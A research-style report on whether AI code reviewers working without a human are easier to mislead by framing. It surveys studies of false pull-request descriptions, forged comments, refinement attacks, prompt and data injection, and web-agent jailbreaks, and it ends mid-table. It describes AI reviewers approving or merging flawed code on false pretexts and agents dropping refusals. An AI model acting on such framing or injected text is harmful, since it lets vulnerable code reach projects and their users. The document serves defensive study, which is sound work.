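# Does removing the human from the loop make an AI reviewer easier to mislead by framing?

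## What an AI reviewer is, and what removing the human changes

An AI reviewer is a program that uses a large language model to read proposed changes to software and judge whether a project can safely accept them. People have traditionally done this work. A developer who wants to change a project's code opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project reviews before merging it into the shared copy. Reviewers look for bugs and security flaws, ask for fixes, and approve or reject the change. In open-source projects, the developer may be a stranger. According to *Pull requests*, a documentation page from the code-hosting site GitHub, anyone who can read a project can copy it, work on the copy, and propose the result, provided the owner allows copying.

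Many projects now use language models for part of their code review, with or without a person waiting for the model's answer. The developer who proposes a change also writes its description, so a misleading description may lead the reviewer to approve a harmful change. The question is whether this happens more easily when no person is involved.

### The pull request and the verdict

The core of a pull request is the diff, the lines of code that it adds and removes. The text around the diff is the metadata: the title, the description, and the commit message, a short note that a developer attaches to each saved step of the work. Code comments appear in the diff, but they count as metadata here because the computer ignores them when the program runs. Their author can write anything in them without changing what the code does.

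A program collects the diff, the metadata and any review instructions the project has written, and passes them to the model as text. Some reviewers, which Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) call autonomous agents in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, also search the project's files, read the history of earlier changes and consult the web. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, divide the resulting review into a verdict and, where the reviewer wants changes, a location in the code and an explanation of what is wrong there. Some researchers count only approvals and rejections, while Mitropoulos and colleagues add an "unclear" class for reviews that raise lesser concerns and recommend caution, so a success rate can depend on how those reviews are counted.

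The model sees metadata such as the description because a diff does not always reveal the purpose of a change. A developer who deletes a safety check may be sabotaging the code, or may be tidying up after somebody moved the check elsewhere, and an honest developer uses the description to explain the change. GitHub notes that Copilot, its AI assistant, is more likely to consult outside systems such as an issue tracker when the description refers to them. Metadata can therefore influence both the evidence a model gathers and the weight it gives that evidence.

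### Asking for advice and running unattended

The interactive assistant is at one end of the range. A person asks this kind of AI reviewer for advice and reads its answer before deciding. With Copilot, the person requests a review of a pull request and waits, usually for less than 30 seconds according to GitHub. Copilot posts comments on the code, each labelled high, medium or low severity. The person reads them, perhaps goes back to the diff, and decides. By default, Copilot's review does not count towards the approvals that a project may require, and GitHub advises users to add a human review.

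An autonomous reviewer, at the other end, starts when an event such as a new pull request triggers it, and posts a verdict without anyone asking. It runs in a CI/CD pipeline, the automated steps that test, review and release code. Mitropoulos and colleagues reproduce the set-up of xbmc, an open-source media player. When somebody opens a pull request or marks a draft as ready, the pipeline starts a fresh machine, copies the project onto it and launches Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a standing prompt. The prompt lists what to look for, including security vulnerabilities. The model's instructions are to be extremely brief, to post a comment if it finds issues, and to approve if everything looks good.

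Many deployments fall in between, because how a review starts does not determine how it ends. The managed service in Anthropic's *Code Review* can start automatically on every new pull request, but it only posts findings and neither approves nor blocks anything. A team that wants those findings to block a merge must build that check itself. Copilot can also start automatically, and under a setting introduced in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let its approval count as a required approval. The tool in Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* has one mode that waits for someone to mention it in a comment and another that an event triggers. A project can therefore remove the person who starts the review and keep the person who decides on the merge, who matters more for security, or it can do the reverse.

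### False reasons and planted orders

Suppose a web shop's code checks that an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it before displaying it, and a pull request deletes that check. An AI reviewer rejects the change when it is titled "Delete ownership check on invoices", since any customer could then read everyone else's invoices. It approves the same change when the title is "Remove duplicate check, login already covers this". The reason given in that title is false, because logging in establishes who the customer is, not which invoices they may see. A framing effect is a change of verdict like this one, caused by how something is presented while its content stays the same. It can occur without bad faith, as a careless developer might sincerely believe the second title. In a framing attack, someone deliberately writes the metadata to make a harmful change look safe, without giving the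 model any instruction to obey.

In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker plants text in the model's input that the model treats as an instruction, such as an order to approve whatever follows. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the problem arises because the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a precise notation for the difference. It divides a model's input into the instruction I, trusted data T (such as the platform's record of who wrote a comment) and untrusted data U (such as the comment's text). An attacker can write only in U. When an instruction injection succeeds, the model's output is nearly the same as if the attacker's text had been in I. The paper adds a second kind of injection, in which the output is nearly the same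 as if the text had been in T. The agent then keeps to its task but works from forged records.

In these terms, a framing attack leaves the attacker's text in U. The model processes the text as a contributor's claim about the code, but the claim still sways the verdict. For example, a description that falsely mentions a colleague's approval is framing, whereas text that leads the model to misread the platform's own approval record is data injection.

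The distinction matters for defence. Against the best agent defences that Choi and colleagues tried, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time, but forged data succeeded in up to 50 percent of cases, because those defences only try to stop data from being treated as instructions. Framing should get past them too, because it gives the reviewer a false reason rather than an instruction.

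### Five changes at once

When a project moves from an assistant to an autonomous reviewer, five things tend to change together: the model's judgement, the number of attempts an attacker gets, the reviewer's permissions, whether its decisions get a second check, and the configuration.

Removing the person affects the model's judgement only by changing the text the model receives. Given the same text and tools, a model will produce the same range of answers whether or not anyone reads them. In a chat, a person asks a question, which may be pointed, and can follow it up. In a pipeline, a standing prompt replaces that question, and the model fills much of its input with files and history that it has looked up itself. It is not obvious whether this makes the model easier or harder to mislead. Mitropoulos and colleagues observe that access to the full project and its history favours the defender,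 since the history can show that a change undoes an earlier security fix. But a longer search also gives the model more material that it could use to justify the attacker's story.

In a one-shot attack, the attacker submits once and makes no use of the reviewer's answer. In a refinement attack, the attacker rewrites the submission after each rejection, using the reviewer's feedback. A human reviewer who sees the fifth version of a rejected change will probably grow wary, but an AI reviewer that starts afresh each time has no memory of the first four unless someone gives it a record of them. Gong and colleagues point out that explaining why a change failed also tells an attacker what may get it approved. They cite an experiment in which honest coding agents revised 100 rightly rejected patches. The revisions solved the problem in 8 percent of cases when the agents received only the verdict,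 and in 21 percent when they received an explanation.

Removing the human does not by itself give an attacker repeated attempts to mislead the reviewer. Copilot's automatic review examines a pull request only once unless somebody requests another review or configures it to review every new push. However, an attacker who can see a project's review configuration may rehearse on a private copy and submit only the best version.

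A reviewer's permissions determine whether it may comment, approve, merge, alter files or read secrets. Less human involvement doesn't necessarily mean broader permissions. In Anthropic's sample files, the workflow that waits for a mention from a person has write access to the project's code, while the one that automatically reviews new pull requests has only read access.

The second look is an independent check by a person after the AI reviewer has given its verdict. Having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee an independent check, since someone who reads only the AI's summary before merging the code has checked very little.

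The rest is configuration: the prompt, the model, the tools, how thorough the review is, and whose pull requests trigger it. Products differ in these settings regardless of how autonomous they are, so a comparison between two products is partly a comparison of their defaults. Copilot's code review does not let users switch the model, while a project that runs Claude Code in its own pipeline can write the prompt and pick the model. By default, Anthropic's workflow tool also does not run for users without write access to the project, so a stranger's malicious pull request cannot trigger a review unless someone relaxes that setting.

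### What "amplify" can mean

The claim that autonomy amplifies framing could mean that an attack misleads the model more often, that the resulting wrong verdict leads to a merge more often because nobody catches it, or that a merged mistake does more damage, for instance because the pipeline releases the code within minutes. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a model could be misled just as often in a pipeline as in a chat window while the project becomes far less safe.

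A simple formula keeps the first two meanings apart:

chance of a bad merge = chance that the AI approves within k attempts × chance that the person misses the flaw, given that approval

As a made-up example, suppose an AI reviewer has a 10 percent chance of approving a framed pull request at each attempt, and a person who takes a second look misses the flaw 30 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one AI approval in k attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.10)^k, or about 65 percent for ten attempts. Removing the second look raises the miss rate at that stage from 30 percent to 100 percent.

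| Invented case | AI approves | Person misses | Bad merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, second look | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Ten attempts, second look | 65% | 30% | 20% |
| One attempt, no second look | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Ten attempts, no second look | 65% | 100% | 65% |

The danger grows almost 22-fold from the first row to the last, even though the model is no easier to fool on any given attempt. Extra attempts account for a factor of 6.5, and removing the human accounts for a factor of 3.3.

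The arithmetic rests on two assumptions of independence, and both are doubtful. The first is that repeated attempts are independent of each other. If one harmful change in ten always gets through and the other nine never do, the average chance per attempt is still 10 percent, but submitting the same change ten times works no better than submitting it once. In a refinement attack, however, each version draws on the last rejection, so the chance of approval may rise with each round. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

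The person may also tend to miss the same harmful changes as the model. Suppose there are 100 harmful pull requests, of which a person reviewing alone would miss 30, and the AI approves 20. If the two reviewers' errors were unrelated, the person would miss 6 of those 20. But the changes that mislead the model may be the subtle ones, or the ones with the most plausible descriptions, and the person reads the same descriptions. If the person misses 15 of the 20, then 15 harmful changes get merged instead of 6, even though the person's overall miss rate is still 30 in 100. Seeing the AI's approval could also reassure the person and lead them to miss more.

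The human reviewer may also adopt the model's error. In one attack that Choi and colleagues describe, a malicious pull request contains a forged tool response, and the agent merges it without reviewing the actual code. Someone who relied on the agent's account of the change without opening the diff would presumably be misled too. This attack uses forged data rather than framing, but a model that has accepted a false reason could pass on its error in the same way. Conceivably, people could instead be better at catching the attacks that fool the model. Mitropoulos and colleagues expect, but did not test, that their artificial pull requests would make human reviewers suspicious. If elaborate arguments persuade models but put people on guard, a human reviewer would catch more of the attacks the model approved than that person's general record suggests.

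The formula leaves out cases where a person merges a change against the AI's advice, which add a little to the danger wherever people make the decision. Covering the third meaning of "amplify" would mean multiplying the result by the average damage from a merged flaw. The formula also suits framing better than injection, because an agent with broad permissions may run harmful commands for an attacker even if nothing is merged.

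### What a clean test needs

To test whether autonomy itself makes framing more effective, a study would have to hold the model, the diff, the wording of the metadata and the number of attempts fixed, and vary only the deployment mode or only the human decision. The best-known comparison does not isolate autonomy in this way, because its two arms differ in model, cases, attempts and configuration. In the first version of their paper, Mitropoulos and colleagues report that attacks succeeded in 35 percent of cases against Copilot, used as an interactive assistant, and 88 percent against Claude Code, running as an autonomous reviewer, where the attacker could rewrite rejected submissions.

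*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of the design. Its harmful diffs reintroduce security flaws that a project has already repaired. Each flaw has a CVE (the public catalogue entry for a disclosed vulnerability) or a similar public record, so there is little room to dispute that the change is harmful. The benchmark presents the flaws under 15 different stories without changing the code, which separates a reviewer's weakness for stories from its inability to spot the flaw. It also records whether a rejection names the security problem, because a reviewer that rejects a dangerous change over its style has not detected the flaw. It does not vary the deployment mode, since all eight reviewers work as agents with tools and no person makes the decision.

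A full test would present every diff with a neutral and a reassuring description, in both a chat and a pipeline. Suppose (these numbers are again invented) that the model in the chat approves 10 percent of harmful changes under neutral descriptions and 30 percent under reassuring ones, and that in the pipeline the figures are 25 and 45. The reassuring words add 20 points in both settings, and the pipeline is worse at finding flaws under either description. Comparing only the 30 with the 45 would wrongly suggest that autonomy strengthens framing. In relative terms, however, framing has a larger effect in the chat, where it triples approvals, than in the pipeline, where it not quite doubles them. The experimenters should therefore choose their measure before they see the results. They also need to include harmless pull requests, because otherwise a reviewer that rejects everything would appear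 resistant to framing.

"Deployment mode" is hard to define. If the chat model sees only the diff while the pipeline model can search the whole project, the experiment has varied the tools. If both have the same tools, they differ only in the prompt and how the request is made. That difference may have little effect, which would be worth knowing.

Measuring the human's contribution requires a separate experiment. Reviewers would receive the same framed pull requests, randomly assigned to come with or without the AI's approval, and nobody would see the same flaw twice. The reviews done without the approval would show how much people miss on their own. Comparing them with the other reviews would show how much seeing the AI's approval weakens the human check.

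## Model-only experiments: how wording changes the verdict on identical code

Researchers can test a model for framing effects without a pipeline by changing the text around a piece of code and comparing the verdicts. These experiments indicate how susceptible the model itself is to framing, apart from any effect of removing the human.

### One file, five prompts

The first study in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, including Mitropoulos, 2026) tested how wording affects models' verdicts on identical code. It used models alone, though the paper later attacks working pipelines. The team drew 250 pairs of source files from open-source projects. Each pair had a file with a publicly catalogued vulnerability and its repaired version. Three vulnerable files were discarded because their content was missing, which left 497 files. The flaws were cross-site scripting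 (an attacker's script runs in another user's browser), SQL injection (an attacker's input alters a database query), and reading or writing memory outside a buffer's limits. The median file had 707 lines, and the median repair changed only five.

Six models judged every file under five prompts, for a total of 14,910 queries. One prompt was neutral. Another suggested that the file might contain vulnerabilities, and a stronger version asserted that it contained a specific type. A fourth suggested that the code was secure, and a stronger version asserted that it was free of specific types of vulnerability. The task and the answer format stayed the same. The table gives the share of files that each model flagged as vulnerable under the neutral prompt and under the strong "no bug" prompt.

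| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral | Vulnerable files, "no bug" | Repaired files, neutral | Repaired files, "no bug" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

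GPT-4o-mini flagged 240 of the 247 vulnerable files under the neutral prompt but only 9 under the strong reassurance. The strong reassurance lowered detection by about 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 for Claude Opus 4.5, though the drop for Opus was not statistically significant. The milder reassurance lowered detection by 54 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 23 for GPT-4o-mini, but by less than 2 points for each of the other four models. The prompts that suggested a bug could hardly raise detection, because most models already flagged nearly everything. Haiku's detection had room to rise, but it changed erratically, falling by 25 points with the mild hint of a bug and rising by 15 with the strong assertion.

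In this experiment the reassurance was part of the question, which comes from the reviewer's operator, and a model has better reason to believe its operator than a stranger's metadata. The figures therefore show how far wording can change a model's verdict, but an outsider could probably achieve less with the same words. Fixed claims of authority and correctness had little effect on the pipelines when the team put them in pull request metadata. An interactive assistant may even be easier to mislead this way than a pipeline, because a person who asks a chatbot to confirm that a change is safe puts the reassurance in the question, as this experiment did, whereas a pipeline uses the same standing prompt for every pull request.

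### Willingness to flag and ability to detect

Under the neutral prompt, five of the six models flagged at least 88 percent of the repaired files as vulnerable. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2 percent of the vulnerable files and 96.8 percent of the repaired ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Under the reassuring prompt, it called almost every file safe, but it is hard to say that the framing made it miss vulnerabilities it had detected.

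A model's willingness to flag is how readily it calls code vulnerable, whether or not it is. Its ability to detect is how well it separates vulnerable code from safe code, measured roughly by the difference between its flagging rates on the two. For Sonnet 4.5, this difference was under 2 percentage points with the neutral prompt and about 21 with the strong reassurance. For Opus 4.5, it rose from about 8 to 18, and it also rose for the other four models. Part of the increase may reflect ability the models already had, since two rates close to 100 percent cannot differ by much. But these numbers provide no evidence that reassurance made the models worse at distinguishing the files.

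The models' explanations support the same conclusion. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked by hand whether each flag on a vulnerable file named the actual flaw. Under the neutral prompt, Opus 4.5 was the only model for which a minority of flags named an unrelated problem, at 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for Haiku. Under the strong reassurance, the share of flags that named the right flaw rose from 54.0 to 61.5 percent for Opus and from 42.4 to 58.5 percent for Sonnet. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates gives the proportion of all vulnerable files in which the model found the actual flaw. With the reassurance, that proportion rose from 52 to 55 percent for Opus and from 41 to 44 percent for Sonnet. By this count, neither model lost real findings overall, and the flags that disappeared were mostly mistaken. GPT-4o-mini fared much worse, naming the right flaw in only 8 of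 the 247 files after the reassurance.

Some flags on repaired files are correct. Of the 240 the team examined, a quarter pointed to real bugs unrelated to the one already repaired. For Opus 4.5, the strongest model, the share was 57.5 percent. The repaired columns of the table therefore overstate the false alarms, especially for that model. When a flag was wrong, the model had most often overlooked a check in the code or made a false statement about what the code does.

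Even if framing removes only mistaken flags, it can still let harmful code through. In a pipeline where any serious objection blocks the merge, an objection made for the wrong reason still keeps a harmful change out. But this accidental protection has little value, because a reviewer that objects to 19 repaired files in 20 would also block most honest work, and a project would have to loosen it or ignore it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) calls the mismatch between a reviewer's verdict and its identification of the flaw the Verdict–Diagnosis gap. In its tests, the number of blocks based on the actual vulnerability differed 2.5-fold even when the verdict totals were identical.

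### Reputation, task wording and earlier verdicts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five open models. They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions with their repaired versions, and 2,212 vulnerable functions in Java and Python. Using labels from psychology, they varied the code author's reputation ("halo"), the result of an earlier security check ("anchoring") and the wording of the task ("framing"). Their "framing" covers only the task wording, so it is narrower than the sense used so far in this report.

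Each cue had a reassuring and an alarming form. The author might be a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, for example. Let f(C, S) equal 1 if the model calls the code S vulnerable in the context C, and 0 if it calls it safe. With C⁺ as the reassuring context and C⁻ as the alarming one, a model is susceptible to a cue if, over the whole set of functions,

Pr[f(C⁺, S) = 1] − Pr[f(C⁻, S) = 1] ≠ 0

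To compare models that start from different levels, the team divides by the neutral result:

susceptibility = |R₋ − R₊| / R₀

Here R is recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags, in the alarming, reassuring and neutral contexts respectively. For example, if a model flags 60 percent of vulnerable functions in the neutral context, 50 percent in the reassuring one and 70 percent in the alarming one (invented numbers), its susceptibility is (70 − 50) / 60, or 33 percent. Averaged over models, languages and two versions of each cue, susceptibility was 33.2 percent for task wording, 23.5 percent for earlier results and 18.4 percent for reputation. Susceptibility measures the gap between the alarming and reassuring contexts, so the 33.2 percent figure does not mean that a reassuring prompt makes a model miss a third of all vulnerabilities.

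The share of that gap that comes from reassurance depends on the wording. In one pair of prompts, the first mentioned the benefit of correctly clearing safe code and the second mentioned the damage from a missed vulnerability. On the C and C++ functions, the benefit prompt cut recall by an average of 25 points from the neutral level, and the damage prompt left it almost unchanged. Another pair consisted of a request to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines and a request to identify possible violations. The request to identify violations raised recall by 16 points, and the request to verify lowered it by less than 4. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that verifying and finding violations are different tasks, so this second result is not purely an effect of framing.

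The code author's reputation influenced the open models about six times as strongly as the commercial ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average effect was close to zero, but individual verdicts still changed. With one pair of author descriptions, the model missed 12 vulnerable functions only when the author was described as senior and 15 only when the author was described as junior. The team interprets this as two opposing effects that cancel out, but random variation between runs would produce much the same pattern.

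Precision, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 whatever the cue. Half the functions in that test were vulnerable, so flagging at random would give 0.50. Across 48 combinations of model, cue and version, each additional point of recall came with almost exactly one additional point of false alarms (regression slope 0.994). Shahriar and colleagues compare the cues to a volume knob because they make a model flag more or less without making it more accurate. An unexpected cue led GPT-5.2 to flag nine vulnerable functions that it had previously called safe, but the model identified the actual flaw in only two of them.

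The team then simulated a scanner that reads pull requests, and played a malicious contributor who controls only the metadata. The one-shot attack combined a forged author identity, a remark about the benefit of correct approvals and a list of checks that the code had supposedly passed. Among vulnerable functions that the model had flagged without metadata, the attack changed the verdict to "safe" in 97 percent of cases for LLaMA 3.3 and in 75 to 93 percent for the other four open models. The commercial models were harder to mislead, with rates of 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for GPT-5.2 and 16 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Against Claude, the remark about approvals worked better alone, changing the verdict in 33 percent of cases.

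These percentages come from a comparison with no metadata at all, so they cannot separate the effect of the forged claims from the effect of an ordinary, honest description. Also, if the models' precision was close to one half, many of the detections that the attack suppressed may have been correct only by chance.

### Why a false assurance works better than a false alarm

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that false claims that code is safe and false claims that it is dangerous move verdicts by different amounts. They gave models notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes on vulnerable functions falsely stated that the missing safety check was present, and some notes on repaired functions falsely stated that a check was missing or gave no protection. They compared the effect of these false notes with that of true notes about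 the same operations in the same function, so the presence of notes alone cannot explain the difference.

Deepseek-chat found 64 percent of the vulnerable functions when given false assurances, compared with 75 percent when given true notes. It correctly cleared 79 percent of the repaired functions when given false alarms, compared with 67 percent when given true notes. The false alarms improved its accuracy because they drew its attention to the relevant operation, where it found the supposedly missing check.

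Liu and Gao summarise the difference in three quantities:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for repaired functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If framing changed only a model's willingness to flag code, the asymmetry would be about zero. The researchers developed the measure on four model configurations, then fixed their hypothesis and tested it on seven new models. On average, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 0.11, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 0.06. The mean asymmetry was 0.16 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances reduced detection by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models, while false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any model.

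The models could often have detected the false assurances if asked to check them. In its ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80 percent of its answers and false assurances in 28 percent. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances. A model told that a check exists has less reason to look for it than one told that it is missing. This explains only part of the difference, because proving that a check is absent is also harder than finding one that is present. Across 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false alarm about the repaired function in 48 pairs, but every false assurance about the vulnerable function in only 36.

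The volume-knob account therefore fits general cues, such as an author's reputation, better than specific claims about the code. A specific false assurance can hide a flaw that the model would have recognised if it had checked for it. But the size of the effect varies. On a new set of functions, deepseek-chat's drop shrank to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant, while qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected, dropped 11 points.

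Liu and Gao's notes also reached the model as tool output, which it had some reason to trust. A similar claim written by an attacker in a code comment should be less likely to persuade it.

### False comments that fail and false comments that succeed

Two studies of false comments reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short code samples with one vulnerability each and tested eight models on them. The main test compared bare code with the same code plus false comments, such as a claim that a security team had already approved it. The comments changed detection rates by at most 5 percentage points in either direction, and no change was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 95 to 94 percent and GPT-5.2 from 93 to 92. The weakest model rose from 53 to 58 percent. More elaborate deceptions were no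 more effective, but Thornton tried them on only 30 samples, which happened to be easy ones.

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), by contrast, found that false comments could mislead four vulnerability detectors almost completely. An attacking model wrote 125 working functions containing a null-pointer flaw, which makes a program fail when it follows a pointer that leads nowhere. It then added comments that falsely explained why the flaw could not occur. With these comments, each detector missed between 91 and 100 percent of the flaws it had caught without them. However, the attacking model had read the detector's reasoning and could try ten styles of comment, refining each up to five times, for a total of up to 60 attempts per flaw.

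| What the attacker does | Share of detections lost |
|---|---|
| Adds one fixed comment | 3–17%, depending on the detector |
| Adds one plain comment tailored to the detector's reasoning | 32%, averaged over detectors |
| Tries ten tailored comments in different styles | 43–100%, depending on the detector |
| Refines them for up to five rounds | 91–100%, depending on the detector |

Thornton used only fixed comments, so the first row is the relevant comparison, and there the studies' results are much closer. They are closer still when counted the same way. Thornton reports the net change, in which new detections offset lost ones, while Wu and Nita-Rotaru count only the losses. In Thornton's data, the false comments led Llama 3.3 to miss 12 flaws it had found in bare code and to find 11 it had missed, for a net loss of one. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's method would give an attack success rate of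 12 in 72, or 17 percent, for the same result.

Counting only losses also treats random verdict changes as successes. One of the *ALIBI* detectors flagged 105 of the 125 uncommented functions in one run and 98 in another, so some of its verdicts changed even without comments. Up to 60 attempts against such a detector would produce some successes by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain most of them, since the detectors' explanations in the paper's examples repeat the false claims as reasons for calling the code safe.

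Other differences in design probably contribute. The *ALIBI* detectors run on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models, all weaker than the commercial models in Thornton's test. But Thornton's open models showed no net effect either, so the difference in models cannot be the whole explanation. The type of flaw may matter more. Whether a pointer can be null often depends on code elsewhere, so a comment about that code could be true and, if so, would settle the question. Many of Thornton's samples contain flaws that are easy to recognise in the code itself, such as a database query built from raw user input, and a comment does little to make these look safe. Similarly, Shahriar and colleagues found that reputation shifted detection by an average of 17 points for flaws that require reasoning about the program's behaviour and 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern.

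Thornton's scoring was also more lenient. The models had to list vulnerabilities, and an answer counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the flaw, so a passing mention could be enough. The *ALIBI* detectors had to label the code vulnerable or safe, and a small doubt can change that label. Some of Thornton's comments also told the reviewer not to report the flaw, which makes them partly prompt injection, and recent models may resist an order better than a plausible reason. Neither study's main test included safe code, so neither can show whether its comments changed how willing the models were to flag code or how well they could detect flaws.

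### Warning the model, and testing newer ones

Telling the model to distrust what it reads has had mixed results. In Thornton's test, 14 misses appeared only with false comments, and a prompt that called all comments untrusted reduced these to 4. In the simulated scanner of Shahriar and colleagues, a detailed warning about metadata lowered the combined attack's success rate from 33 to 9 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 45 to 6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised it from 16 to 25 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The refined comments of Wu and Nita-Rotaru still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on three of the four detectors despite warnings. Some detectors described the comment as untrusted but later restated its claim as fact.

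Liu and Gao's results are a reason for caution about any single success of this kind. Presenting the analyser's assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions, but on new functions the gain fell to 8 points and was no longer significant. A separate call that checked every claim and showed the model which ones the code contradicted held up better. It raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent on functions set aside for the test. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not significant.

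Evidence on the newest models is thin. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models in these experiments were all available by February 2026. Liu and Gao included two Qwen 3.7 models dated June and July 2026, and false assurances lowered their detection rates by 13 and 14 points, although both ran with reasoning mode switched off. A newer version is not always harder to mislead. In the same test, false assurances hardly changed Kimi K2.6's detection rate, largely because it flagged almost everything, but they lowered the rate of its successor, K3, by 19 points.

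## The same model as a chat assistant and as an agent

The experiments on wording changed the text around the code but not the model's role. To isolate the effect of the role, a study has to test the same model on the same task, both as a chatbot and as an agent that can act through tools such as a browser or a command line. When Mitropoulos and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often against Claude Code than against Copilot, the product and the model differed as well as the role. Researchers outside code review have run better-controlled comparisons, but they mostly measured whether a model carries out a harmful request or follows a planted instruction, not whether it is misled by a false description.

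### Turning a chatbot into a web agent

In 2024, Kumar, Lau and colleagues reported that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to jailbreak, or talk out of refusing, once they controlled a browser. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause by adding the parts of a web agent to GPT-4o one at a time. The researchers gave each version the same ten harmful requests, three times each, and relied mainly on human judges to sort the responses. A response counted as a clear denial only if the model refused and stopped.

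| Set-up | Clear denials |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, with the request in the user's message | 100% |
| Request also placed in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | 93.3% |
| The same, with the model choosing browser actions one step at a time | 73.3% |
| The same, with a running record of past actions and web pages (the full agent) | 53.3% |

Giving the model a list of browser actions had no effect when the request appeared only in the user's message. When the request was also in the system prompt, the list lowered clear denials by 10 percentage points if the model planned all its actions in advance, and by 20 if it chose them step by step. The full agent also paraphrased the user's request before acting on it. When Chiang and colleagues passed on the original wording instead, clear denials rose from 53.3 to 66.7 percent.

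On mock websites, the full agent completed the harmful task in a third of the runs. On real websites, clear denials fell to 10 percent, but the agent completed the task in only 3.3 percent of runs, probably because real pages are harder to operate. That difficulty would give a code reviewer little protection, since its harmful action is the simple one of posting an approval.

Each row of the table covers 30 runs, so the first drop is a difference of two runs. Each 20-point drop is a difference of six runs, which two of the ten requests could account for. The overall fall from 30 clear denials to 16 is harder to attribute to chance, but the ranking of the parts is tentative. The model also dates from August 2024.

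### Later comparisons point in both directions

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model refused 58 percent of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3 percent of the same requests as an agent.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models on 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and a version with tools. They counted how often a refusal in chat failed to carry over:

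divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call / all requests refused in chat

Divergence ranged from 10 percent for Command R 7B to 52 percent for Qwen3 14B. The comparison is imperfect because the versions with tools named specific tools. Divergence also counts only the cases where a model did worse with tools, and leaves out requests that it answered in chat but handled safely with tools. In the raw totals, three of the five models made unsafe tool calls less often than they had failed to refuse in chat. Command R, for example, failed to refuse 33 percent of the harmful requests in chat and made unsafe tool calls on 11 percent. But this doesn't make it a careful agent, because those 11 percent were the only harmful requests on which it called a tool at all.

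Results for commercial models are also mixed. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models alone with the same models inside harnesses, the software that supplies an agent's tools and instructions. The attack, PAIR, automatically rewrites a harmful request in search of a version that works. It succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 2 percent of cases with the model alone and 60 percent in each of two chemistry harnesses. It succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 56 percent of cases with the model alone and 36 percent in one of those harnesses. Each percentage comes from a single run of 50 cases, so the drop for GPT-5.2 is 10 cases and the rise for GPT-5.5 is 29.

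The same paper shows that refusal rates can be a misleading measure of safety. When researchers put harmful requests directly to GPT-6 Luna, it refused 46 percent of them when run on its own and only 9 percent inside a drug-research harness. Yet it gave harmful answers to few of the requests in either setup, 2.7 percent on its own and 1.3 percent in the harness.

The newest models do not necessarily stop refusing harmful requests when they run as agents. Claude Opus 5 refused 94 percent of malicious computer-use tasks without extra safeguards, according to the system card (safety report) Anthropic published with the model in July 2026. Anthropic did not run the same tasks as a chat, so the model may still refuse less often as an agent, but any drop would be much smaller than the one in Llama 3.1 8B.

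### Prompt injection on different surfaces

Developers also publish prompt-injection results for the same model on several surfaces, the kinds of environment an agent works in. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against four Claude models in Anthropic's July tests, all with extended reasoning on. Each cell gives the figure without safeguards first, then the figure with them.

| Model | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | Browser, 10 attempts per scenario |
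|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
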